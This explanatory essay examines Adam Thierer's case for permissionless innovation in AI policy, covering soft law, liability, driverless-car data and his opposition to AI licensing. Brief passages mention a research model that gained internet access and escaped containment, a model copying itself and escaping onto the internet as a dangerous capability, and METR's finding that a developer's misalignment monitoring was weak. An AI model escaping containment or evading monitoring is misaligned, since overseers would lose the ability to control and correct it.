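# Adam Thierer on Permissionless Innovation and Artificial Intelligence

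## What permissionless innovation means and the argument for applying it to AI

Permissionless innovation is the policy principle that people should be allowed to try new technologies without asking a government first, unless someone makes a compelling case that the technology will do serious harm. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has spent much of his career defending the principle, and he wants governments to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). Developers would be free to build and release AI systems, and existing law, the courts and voluntary standards would deal with most problems that arise afterwards.

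Thierer started in 1991 at the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says a single conversation about the internet led him to move from trade policy to digital technology. He went on to the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Progress & Freedom Foundation, all free-market think tanks in the United States, and then worked at the Mercatus Center from 2010 to 2022, according to his staff profile, Mercatus Center's *Adam Thierer*. He has since been at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government. Mercatus is on a campus of George Mason University in Virginia, but private donors fund it. The Koch family of industrialists has been a major donor since the mid-1980s, and Charles Koch is an emeritus member of the board. The center supports federal deregulation, which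 matters when its estimates depend on a choice of assumptions.

### Two defaults and the burden of proof

Thierer set out the idea in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, whose second edition came out in 2016. Thierer, O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) applied the book's definition to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*: "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Under this definition, society can address problems later, if they develop at all, and should depart from the default only when there is a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm.

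The opposite default is the precautionary principle. Under Thierer and colleagues' definition, governments hold innovations back "until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harms" to individuals, groups, laws, cultural norms or traditions. Few actual rules are that strict, and many policies are possible between the two defaults. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Drug regulators weigh benefits against side effects and do not require proof that a drug is harmless.

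Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle differ over who bears the burden of proof. Suppose a company writes a program that reads X-rays, and nobody yet knows how often it misses a tumour. Under permissionless innovation, a hospital may use the program until a critic shows that it is dangerous, whereas under the precautionary principle it must wait until the company shows that the program is safe. Two people who agree on every known fact about the program can still disagree about what the hospital should do, because they apply different defaults when facts are missing, as they usually are with a new technology.

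Thierer strongly prefers *ex post* remedies, which apply after harm has occurred, such as lawsuits and recalls, to *ex ante* rules, which apply before a product's release. He and his co-authors turn this preference into three rules. First, governments should avoid prior restraints, which stop an activity before it happens, such as licence requirements. They should also tell entrepreneurs early which old rules apply to them, since uncertainty can hurt a new firm as much as a strict rule does. Second, governments should base policy on evidence, not worst-case hypotheticals, and the opponents of a technology should carry the burden of proof. Third, governments should prefer flexible, bottom-up solutions to controls from above. These solutions include education, social pressure, industry self-regulation, the common law that judges develop case by case, and soft law, meaning codes and standards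 without direct legal force.

Thierer and colleagues make an exception for some government uses of AI. Some police forces use software to predict which neighbourhoods need patrols, and some judges consult programs that score how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Thierer and colleagues think more public oversight is "perhaps" appropriate here because the state is the customer, and the public should be able to inspect such software as it would any government contractor's work. By that reasoning, an employer or landlord who scores people with the same technique would face no extra oversight, and people treated unfairly would have to rely on existing discrimination law.

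### How much harm makes a compelling case

The definition sets no numerical threshold. The nearest thing to a test is in a footnote in the 2017 paper, where the authors allow that tighter regulation may be warranted when the threatened harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Thierer used the same five adjectives years later in the interview with the R Street Institute to describe when there are "higher grounds" for some variant of precaution, so this appears to be his settled view.

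Very few harms will meet all five conditions. Asbestos causes cancer decades after exposure, so the harm is not "immediate". A product that kills a few hundred people a year would probably not count as "catastrophic". For a new technology, "highly probable" is the hardest condition to meet, because the evidence needed to establish a probability often comes only from use. Thierer and his co-authors do accept that, even below this threshold, AI applications that generate "substantial risks to public welfare" may warrant more regulatory attention, with outright prohibition as a last resort.

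They also reproduce a ten-point checklist for policymakers that ends with a strict benefit-cost analysis, which can give a different answer from the footnote's five adjectives. If a technology had a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a million people, a benefit-cost analyst would count 10,000 expected deaths. Someone applying the footnote would find that the harm is not highly probable and let the technology go ahead. The paper does not rank the two standards, so the meaning of "compelling" is unclear in the cases where people disagree most.

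### The hidden cost of delay

Thierer's case for putting the burden of proof on critics begins with the harm caused by delay. When regulators block a good product, they harm people nobody can identify, while the victims of a bad product they approve are visible to everyone. Thierer thinks policymakers tend to be too cautious and don't count the people harmed when good products are blocked.

In *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, Thierer and Watney (2016) tried to quantify the harm from delaying driverless cars. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had suggested it might approve such cars before sale, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does with aircraft. More than 35,000 people had died on US roads in 2015. FAA certification typically takes three to five years, and it took eight for the Boeing 787.

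Thierer and Watney's model uses an S-shaped adoption curve that begins in 2017 and levels off after 30 years, with driverless cars covering 95% of all miles. They then slowed the curve by a chosen percentage and calculated the extra deaths from the miles that people would still drive themselves. A slowdown of *s* stretches the 30 years to roughly 30/(1 − *s*), and the second column below gives this figure. The last column divides the deaths by the years.

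| Slowdown in adoption | Years until adoption levels off | Extra deaths in total | Extra deaths per year, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 15,500 | 500 |
| 10% | 33 | 34,600 | about 1,050 |
| 25% | 40 | 112,400 | about 2,800 |
| 50% | 60 | 378,500 | about 6,300 |

Thierer and Watney's other assumptions are deliberately modest. Total miles driven grow by 2% a year, and human drivers continue to cause 1.106 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars start out twice as safe as human drivers and become ten times as safe by the end of the 30 years. Each one covers 1.5 times as many miles as the car it replaces, because riding in it is cheap and easy. Because of the extra driving, replacing a human-driven mile cuts expected deaths by only 25% at first (1 − 1.5/2) and by 85% at the end (1 − 1.5/10).

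The argument that premarket approval would slow adoption is much weaker. Thierer and Watney admit that nobody can predict the size of the slowdown, so they picked percentages. Their table estimates the cost of a delay of a given size but offers no evidence that approval would cause one. They point out that since 1985 producer prices have risen 167% for civilian aircraft and 43% for cars, and they attribute at least part of the gap to the FAA's procedures, but they do not mention that airliners are far safer per mile than cars.

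The model also leaves out any benefit from regulatory approval. An agency that caught a dangerous fault before release would save lives, but the model assumes that the cars improve on a fixed schedule whatever regulators do. A fair comparison would weigh those lives against the ones lost to waiting. Thierer's side can reply that faster release would probably still save more lives. According to a later Mercatus Center comment, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, also estimated that delay would lead to tens or hundreds of thousands of additional deaths in the long term.

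Ten years later, there is evidence on how safe the cars are, most of it from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared federal crash reports with police data on human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The institute's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 82% fewer injury crashes and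 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

An 81% cut makes the cars about five times as safe on that measure, well above the twofold advantage that Thierer and Watney initially assumed. Their figure for human drivers was cautious too, since *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. But they were too generous in assuming that a mile of travel would take 1.5 miles of driving. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which raises the figure to almost two. Even then, at the insurers' injury rate, a mile with a passenger would involve about 60% fewer injury crashes than a human-driven mile.

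None of this yet measures deaths, which the 2016 model counts. At the death rate in the filing, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's benchmarks also exclude freeways, and its current cities get little snow.

The record supports Thierer's belief that driverless cars were worth having early, but it gives much weaker support to his case against prior approval. California requires permits before a company may test or operate cars without a driver, yet more than half of Waymo's driverless miles come from the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Adoption has also fallen far behind the model's curve, even though NHTSA never adopted premarket approval. Waymo's total driverless mileage is less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a single year. Engineering and cost have probably slowed adoption at least as much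 as regulators have.

Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, objected that road trials of driverless cars make commuters "the guinea pigs". Thierer and Watney answered that the public is already part of a long experiment with human drivers, and that the results are terrible. Their answer deals well with total risk but doesn't address her point about consent. Cars are also an unusually favourable case for the argument, because decades of crash statistics make it possible to compare driverless cars with human drivers. For many other uses of AI, nobody has counted the harm done by the AI or by the people it would replace.

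### Regulators' guesses and trial and error

Thierer takes his argument about knowledge from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who published *Searching for Safety* in 1988. Wildavsky reasoned that because rules have to be general and dangers are particular, a rule broad enough to cover every contingency will forbid some actions that would have made people safer. Officials who write rules in advance "frequently guess wrong about which things are dangerous" and compensate with blanket prohibitions. On this view, societies do better when people try things, make mistakes on a small scale and correct them.

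Thierer and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI, since experts cannot agree on what the term covers. They quote the legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who listed four features of AI research that make *ex ante* regulation difficult: it needs little physical infrastructure, developers can design its components separately, the people involved may work in different places, and outsiders may be unable to detect harmful features in the result. Scherer nevertheless proposed an AI statute with a certification process. The last of these features is also a problem for Thierer, because a flaw that an inspector cannot find before release may be just as hard for an injured person to prove in court.

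People learn from mistakes when they survive them, notice them and can trace them to a cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that nobody could learn from an error that ended humanity. Smaller errors can also go unnoticed, and robotaxis are a useful example. Researchers could study robotaxi crashes because NHTSA has required companies to report them since 2021, but it has never required companies to report their mileage. Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the public has learned a good deal about Waymo from trial and error on the roads but very little about other operators. IIHS counted 70 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, Zoox and other operators but could not calculate a crash rate without their mileage.

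A duty to report is a much lighter burden than a prior restraint, and nothing in Wildavsky's argument counts against it. His argument applies to rules that fix a design or ban a use before anyone has experience of it. It has less force against rules that require developers to test, keep records and disclose, because those rules add to what everyone knows.

### The internet of the 1990s

Thierer draws his historical evidence from the commercial internet. The Clinton administration opened the network to business in 1994. Two years later Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, whose section 230 shields online services from liability for what their users post. In its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the White House asked governments to "avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce" and let the private sector lead. The European Union, by contrast, adopted the Data Protection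 Directive in 1995, which set fairly strict limits on collecting and using personal data. Thierer and colleagues argue that the directive stunted the targeted advertising that made Google and Facebook rich, and that venture capitalists then stayed away. By 2015, 11 of the 20 leading internet companies were American and none came from the EU.

Privacy rules could plausibly affect investment through advertising, but that doesn't explain the whole gap between the two continents. The paper itself offers a rival explanation, citing a growing consensus that much of the divergence is "fundamentally cultural", with Americans more willing to take risks and forgive failure. Law and culture may reinforce each other, but then changing the law alone might achieve little. American firms also had a huge home market with one language, deep capital markets and a network that government agencies and universities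 had already built. Once a few of these firms were ahead, each new user made their services more attractive to others.

The other nine companies on the 2015 list were Chinese, Japanese and South Korean. China has always regulated its internet. The state licenses providers, censors content and blocks many foreign rivals. Chinese firms still reached the top twenty, so light regulation is not necessary for success, though it may have helped in the United States.

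Section 230 raises a different difficulty for Thierer's general case against prior restraint, which relies on the courts to deal with harm afterwards. For the internet of the 1990s, the example he most admires, Congress removed much of that remedy, and the ten-point checklist recommends that governments "retain and expand" such immunities. The 1990s therefore tested light rules before release combined with light liability after it. They do not show how the internet would have grown under full liability, which is closer to what Thierer promises the critics of AI.

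### A forecast that failed

The 2017 paper also predicted that most AI would probably remain "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades. Trading software, for example, could not find a route through rush-hour traffic, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not trade gold. The prediction was wrong within about six years. A single large language model can now write software, discuss a diagnosis, plan a journey and analyse a company's accounts, and developers build thousands of products on the same few models.

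The argument about delay still holds for general models, and may even be stronger, since holding back one general model holds back every use of it. Wildavsky's point about bad guesses also holds, as the paper urged humility about forecasts and then made a bad one itself. The idea that mistakes will be small and correctable holds up less well. A fault in a specialised trading program hurts the people who trade with it, whereas a fault in a widely used general model can appear in many products at once.

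The practical advice was the part that depended most on the forecast. Thierer and his co-authors told policymakers to sort AI applications by risk, so that rules for experimental medicine would not also apply to harmless social media tools. Officials can do that when a system has a single purpose that is known at release. The developer of a general model cannot list all its uses, because customers will keep finding new ones. Regulators can still sort uses as they appear, which is consistent with Thierer's reliance on existing law, but someone must then decide who is responsible for a fault in the underlying model.

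Thierer kept permissionless innovation as his default after the release of ChatGPT. His study *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* appeared four months later, in March 2023. In the R Street Institute interview, he calls AI "the most important general-purpose technology of modern times" but still treats precaution as the exception. He warns there that Americans have "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence. That is an overstatement, since reactors still supply nearly a fifth of US electricity, but the country has built very few new ones in decades. He also distinguishes harmful technologies, such as weaponized robots, from tools that only bring new risks. A general model is hard to classify this way because one customer may use it to teach algebra and another to guide a weapon.

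## Soft law, existing regulators and evasive entrepreneurs

Thierer would govern AI in two layers, neither of which needs a new AI statute. In the first, companies, professional bodies and government agencies would agree on voluntary codes and standards, known as soft law. In the second, existing regulators and courts would apply existing laws once an AI system had done harm or its maker had broken a promise. Thierer (2023) sets out this plan most fully in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*. He leaves room for some *ex ante* rules later, but he wants officials to try existing remedies first.

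### How soft law works

Thierer uses "soft law" broadly to include codes of conduct, agency guidance, technical standards, insurance, pressure from campaigners and "sandboxes", in which a regulator lets firms try a product under relaxed rules. He cites a survey in which scholars at Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2016 to 2019. Governments had started more than a third of them.

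He praised one example, the AI Risk Management Framework, in the 2023 study and before Congress. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, released it in January 2023 after workshops and several rounds of public comment. Its four parts are govern, map, measure and manage. A bank that wanted a model to approve loans would put someone in charge of the risks, write down whom the model affects and how it might fail, and test how often it fails and for whom. It would then decide whether to fix the model, restrict it or drop it. NIST sets no passing score, so the bank may decide to accept a model that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten.

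Firms have practical reasons to follow the framework. Business customers may ask them to, and a firm that has followed it can more easily persuade a court that it took reasonable care. A 2025 Texas law offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations while substantially complying with NIST's guidance. Thierer adds that a firm may have to explain publicly why it departed from a code it had adopted.

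NIST can't act against a firm that ignores the framework. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can charge a company with deceiving customers if it falsely claims to follow the framework, but not if it never made the claim. Firms that promise more are therefore more exposed to this kind of enforcement, which gives a careless firm a reason to make few commitments.

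### The pacing problem

Thierer favors soft law mainly because he thinks statutes arrive too late. Technology changes faster than law, which he and other scholars call the pacing problem. An agency can spend years on a formal rule, and by then companies are selling different products. Once people rely on a tool, politicians find it hard to take away. Companies can also move to a state or country with friendlier rules, which Thierer calls innovation arbitrage. He thinks partisan deadlock in Congress makes all this worse.

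In *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, Hagemann, Skees and Thierer (2018) described "the twilight of the traditional regulatory system". They concluded that soft law would become the norm for many technologies "for better or worse", so their argument is partly a forecast and doesn't depend on approving of soft law.

The White House took a similar line in January 2020, when it told federal agencies to weigh costs and benefits before regulating AI and to favour flexible approaches. Abigail Slater, then an executive at Fox Corporation, called this a "clear win" for permissionless innovation in The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* Thierer filed a comment that March titled "OMB's AI Guidance Embodies Wise Tech Governance". (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, which helped to write the guidance.) But President Biden's executive order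 of October 2023 pushed agencies towards closer oversight, and Thierer (2024) complained to a House subcommittee that it treated new AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Companies can't rely on guidance that officials can revise quickly. Thierer pointed out that a later president can change such an order "with the stroke of a pen", and he asked Congress for something more stable.

The forecast has proved half right. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so soft law has not replaced hard law everywhere. But the European Commission had proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. NIST did somewhat better but was also late. Its framework came out two months after ChatGPT, and a companion document on generative AI followed only in July 2024.

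The pacing problem mostly affects detailed rules. A general law against negligence, fraud or discrimination does not go out of date when a product changes, and Thierer relies on this when he argues that judges will adapt the common law to AI. Congress could impose a general duty to test powerful models, and the details could change as the models did. The pacing problem is a good reason to write broad laws, but it doesn't show that compliance should be voluntary.

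### Permissionless and responsible innovation

Thierer's critics often belong to a school called responsible innovation, whose members want developers to consider ethical and social effects while designing a product. Many of them favour precaution. In chapter 7 of *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance*, Thierer (2020) offers soft law as a way to reconcile the two camps, and the 2023 study applies the idea to AI. Thierer accepts two of the critics' aims, building widely shared values into a system's design and keeping humans "in the loop" at critical stages, but he objects to governments imposing them through prior approval. Under his approach, developers would still do the ethical work before release, but in most cases officials could not veto the product.

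This compromise works well enough when the two sides disagree about how to build something, but if they disagree about whether to build it at all, the developer decides. Axon, which makes Tasers, announced in 2022 that it would develop Taser-equipped drones to stop school shootings, although its AI ethics board had advised against the plan. Nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project. Thierer includes the episode in his survey of outside oversight, and it shows that reputation can restrain a firm. But it took a public row to stop Axon after the board's advice had failed, and that row could happen only because outsiders knew about the dispute.

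### Existing regulators and a biased hiring tool

The second layer is existing law. Thierer told the House subcommittee that the federal government already has 2.2 million civilian workers in 436 departments and should give those departments a chance before adding another bureaucracy. Three months later, Thierer (2024) asked Congress's Joint Economic Committee to have every department review its rules on AI, so that Congress could fill any gaps with "targeted remedies". A count of departments doesn't show whether any of them can deal with a particular harm. Hiring software is a useful test because several of the remedies on his list could apply to it.

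Suppose an employer buys software to rank job applicants, and the software marks down people over 50. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers the employer's decision whether a manager or a program made it, so civil rights law is the applicant's best recourse. The vendor may also be liable. In 2025, more than two years after the first applicant sued, a federal judge in California let older applicants bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates.

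The other remedies would help her less. If the vendor advertised its software as unbiased, the FTC could pursue it for deception. The employer could sue the vendor under their contract, but the applicant has no contract with the vendor. A recall wouldn't help either, because the Consumer Product Safety Commission deals with consumer products that might injure people. Product liability law also mainly covers physical injury and property damage.

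Her bigger problem is that she sees a rejection but may never learn that software ranked her, or how it ranked anyone else. Regulators could investigate for her, but they can also choose not to. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which rest on unequal results rather than intent. Such cases are the best fit for a biased algorithm. She can still sue privately if she can get the evidence.

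Audits would produce some of that evidence. Thierer supports voluntary audits but opposes compulsory ones, which he compares to environmental impact statements under the National Environmental Policy Act. By the figures he cites, those statements now average more than 600 pages and take 4.5 years. The comparison is only partly fair, because a public project has to wait for its statement, while a duty to file an assessment need not make a product wait for approval. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, one of the bills he criticises, would have required companies to file their assessments with the FTC.

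His other worry about compulsory audits, that officials could use them to put informal pressure on AI companies, is more persuasive. The Federal Communications Commission used to send broadcasters letters asking about their programmes, and stations took the hint, a practice known as "regulation by raised eyebrow". Soft law carries the same danger, since a request from an agency that can punish a company is hard to refuse. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation* opens by asking whether such regulation can really be voluntary.

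For medical AI, existing law includes the kind of prior approval that Thierer opposes elsewhere. A company generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell software that reads X-rays. Anyone who defends existing regulators in general is also defending that system, unless they make an exception for it.

### Evasive entrepreneurs

Thierer's 2020 book defends evasive entrepreneurs, whom he defines as innovators "who do not always conform to social or legal norms". They use new technology to get around rules they regard as outdated, and often put pressure on officials to change them. Some make changing the law part of their business plan. Uber, for example, offered rides in cities where taxi rules seemed to forbid them, and its popularity with customers put pressure on politicians to legalise the service.

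Thierer thinks evasive entrepreneurship is good for government as well as for consumers. He argues that courts and legislatures no longer restrain officials as the US Constitution intended, so innovation has to help restrain them. He borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that people can improve an organisation by complaining ("voice") or by leaving it ("exit"). *Voice, Exit, and Innovation* (Cato Unbound, 2020) treats innovation as a form of both. A new service lets people escape a bad rule without leaving the country, and officials can see from its popularity that the rule is bad. If they respond by tightening the rule, they may cause more evasion, which Thierer calls the compliance paradox. He asks only that society tolerate "a certain amount" of evasion.

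Hirschman's comparison is weak in one respect, because a customer who leaves a shop bears the consequences herself, whereas a company that evades a safety rule can put strangers at risk. In December 2016 Uber ran self-driving cars in San Francisco without the state's permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person sat behind the wheel. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe. A California permit might not have prevented her death, but the National Transportation Safety Board found serious weaknesses in how Uber managed safety. It recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments, which had been voluntary.

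Thierer presents driverless cars as a model of soft law. Instead of requiring premarket approval, the Department of Transportation issued guidance in numbered versions, like software, with "should consider" in place of "must". Regulators' existing powers also helped at times. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 362,000 vehicles over its driver-assistance software and fixed them with an update. The recall worked because regulators could find a defect in cars already on the road, but such a defect can harm people before regulators find it.

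Evasive entrepreneurship is also in tension with soft law. Soft law depends on firms respecting norms that no court enforces, and evasive entrepreneurs, by Thierer's definition, sometimes ignore social norms as well as legal ones. His answer is that people evade rules that defy common sense, so they would have less reason to evade sensible, flexible ones. A company could then fight an outdated taxi law and still follow a good safety code. But each company judges for itself which rules make sense, and it will probably object more to those that are expensive to follow.

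### When compliance is costly

The main objection to soft law is that firms will drop it when it costs them money. A firm can publish a list of principles at little expense, but it can lose sales to rivals if it delays a product to follow them. Thierer cites a 2022 survey in which 58% of 225 AI start-ups had a set of principles, but that figure doesn't measure how many had ever lost a sale because of them.

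Soft law has a longer record in environmental policy. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese concluded that environmental soft law has real appeal but that decision makers should know its limits, according to Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021). In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme improved their environmental performance more slowly than firms that had not joined.

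Thierer concedes that principles alone are not enough. He suggests certifying AI products or company ethics officers, much as independent bodies already certify electrical goods and privacy professionals. This would help with the problem King and Lenox found, since a certifier can at least withdraw its seal. He falls back on the argument that Congress is unlikely to pass anything better. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, makes the same point in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, suggesting that soft law may be the worst form of governance "except for all the others". This is a fair defence of soft law while legislatures are deadlocked, but it doesn't justify their remaining deadlocked.

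Two episodes from autumn 2026 bear on the objection, though both came after the works in which Thierer set out his theory. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

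This is good evidence that a company will interrupt very valuable work even when no licensing system requires it. It would have been hard to use existing law to force the halt, because the model was still in research and there was no product to recall or customer to compensate. But OpenAI acted after its containment had failed, and a halt of eleven days shows little about how much it would give up. Its rivals did not have to stop. The new reviews work rather like licences, except that OpenAI grants its own approval and can change the terms.

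The other episode concerns Anthropic. In 2023, Thierer had praised the company's red-teaming research, in which staff try to provoke harmful outputs and then correct them. Anthropic claimed that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of that claim in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

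METR gave Anthropic the kind of outside review Thierer recommends, and it was tough on the company. METR had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Customers and journalists, whose pressure is supposed to keep firms honest, had only the public version. METR can publish its criticism, but it cannot make Anthropic improve its monitoring or hold back a model. METR's main reason for reassurance will also weaken as the models become more capable.

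## The case against AI licences, a new AI agency and separate state laws

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency that would license powerful AI models. *Senate Hearing 118-037* shows that he met little resistance. Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can just build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether an agency should be able to grant and revoke AI licences. Altman agreed, as did Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who is usually critical of the industry. Only Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency, though she thought some tools might need a licence.

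Thierer published a reply the same day, "Here Come the Code Cops", and warned in its subtitle of an "FDA for Algorithms". Three weeks later he and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, set out their case in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*. In July he published an essay, "Is Telecom Licensing a Good Model for Artificial Intelligence?" Reason quotes him as saying that America had no "Federal Internet Agency" for the digital revolution and "does not need a Department of AI now".

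### What a licence would require

Altman gave only an outline, but more detailed proposals soon followed. Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued for licences in "Frontier AI Regulation" that July, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included a licensing agency in September.

Under such a scheme, a developer would first check whether its planned model crossed a threshold for compute or capability. If so, it would apply to the agency before release, and perhaps before training. The developer would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as Altman's example of copying itself and escaping onto the internet, and outside auditors would check the results. The agency would then approve the model, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on who could use it. After release, the developer would have to keep reporting problems, and the agency could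 withdraw the licence.

It is hard to decide what an AI licence should cover. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, but companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, so Chilson and Thierer expect many audits to be obsolete before anyone finishes them. Carpenter (2024), a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also lists the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons drug-style approval would suit AI poorly. He allows that critics such as Thierer "may have it right". An agency could require new approval only after a large increase in a system's ability, but it would need a reliable way to measure that increase.

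### Licences as prior restraints

Thierer's first premise is that a licence is a prior restraint, and that the delay it causes does hidden harm. He and Chilson made the point again when Kevin Hassett, the director of President Trump's National Economic Council, said that the administration might let companies release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", like drugs. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after Europeans could buy it, and cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Those estimates cover only drugs that the FDA should have approved sooner. The agency also kept thalidomide off the American market in the early 1960s, when the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

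In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt had already argued against waiting for harm and then suing. He said criminal and tort law could not adequately deal with complex algorithms, because it is hard to predict how they will fail and to assign blame when they do. He proposed an agency that would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm, and could keep the dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

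Tutt's argument is most persuasive for very large harms. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the last $90 billion. Insurance might cover some of the gap, if insurers were willing to sell it. The threat works much better for smaller harms, so Thierer's preference for lawsuits is easier to defend in those cases.

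"Prior restraint" also has a narrower meaning in constitutional law, where courts are very reluctant to let the government stop speech in advance. Chilson and Thierer suggest that if code is speech, algorithms are speech too. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers release a model by giving people access to its weights or its outputs, so that reading would leave the government considerable room to require a licence.

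### Who would control the agency

Chilson and Thierer's second premise is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. They think all agencies tend towards capture, and that single-industry agencies are the most prone to it because the regulator and the established companies both dislike disruption. Established companies that help to write the rules can choose ones that their rivals can't afford. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* likewise argues that Anthropic or OpenAI can absorb the expense of approval far more easily than a start-up can.

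Telecommunications offers good evidence for this worry. In 1963 the company that became MCI asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to run a microwave link between Chicago and St Louis. AT&T, the incumbent, objected, and the commission took six years to approve the link. But the commission also forced AT&T to let customers attach other companies' equipment to its network, so a licensing body can also open a market to competitors.

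Altman's enthusiasm for licences in 2023 is weaker evidence than it looked. According to Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Altman told senators two years later that rules requiring developers to vet systems before release would be "disastrous". As OpenAI's chief executive, he apparently no longer wanted any protection from competition that a licence might have given the company.

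In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, rejects licensing as the solution but still wants a dedicated regulator. An agency that set duties and punished breaches would not control who could enter the market, so incumbents would have less to gain from capturing it, though they could still press for expensive duties.

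Thierer's own alternative is also open to the charge of regulatory capture. He relies on the FDA and the road safety regulator, which each oversee particular industries, and by his and Chilson's reasoning such bodies are the easiest to capture. He needs some further reason to trust them over a new agency, and the one he gives is their experience in the field, which leads to his third premise.

### One regulator for a general technology

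Congress creates agencies to concentrate expertise. Chilson and Thierer accept that AI has a common core of technical knowledge, but they say the knowledge needed to set policy differs from one use to the next. Someone who understands the risks of AI in policing may know nothing about its risks in music. A single agency covering every use of AI would need the expertise of the whole government, and they think it would become "a shadow legislator".

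People who want an agency recognise that it would be hard to decide which firms it should regulate. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stronger regulation, raises the question of what should count as an "AI firm". There is no obvious answer now that banks, hospitals and schools all build on the same models.

The premise fails for risks that come from the model itself. A model that can break into computer networks has that ability whether a bank or a school uses it, and testing for it takes the same skills in both cases. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore apply their licence to wide deployment of the most capable models. In a passage reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*, they noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

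Thierer has since accepted much of this. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he proposed that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the safety and security of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and said Congress could give them more authority and money. One reason he gave was that state officials lack the necessary technical expertise and classified intelligence. This reason relies on specialised expertise, which he and Chilson had said a new AI agency could not offer. He still opposes licences, but he and Wheeler now disagree largely about how much power a federal body should have.

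Thierer's last premise is that existing law already covers most harms. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Chris Coons objected that existing regulators lack money and many of the legal powers they need. Montgomery, who had just defended those regulators, agreed with him. Thierer conceded in his 2025 testimony that some agencies may need more training or resources. Neither more training nor more resources would help much with a dangerous model that is still inside a laboratory.

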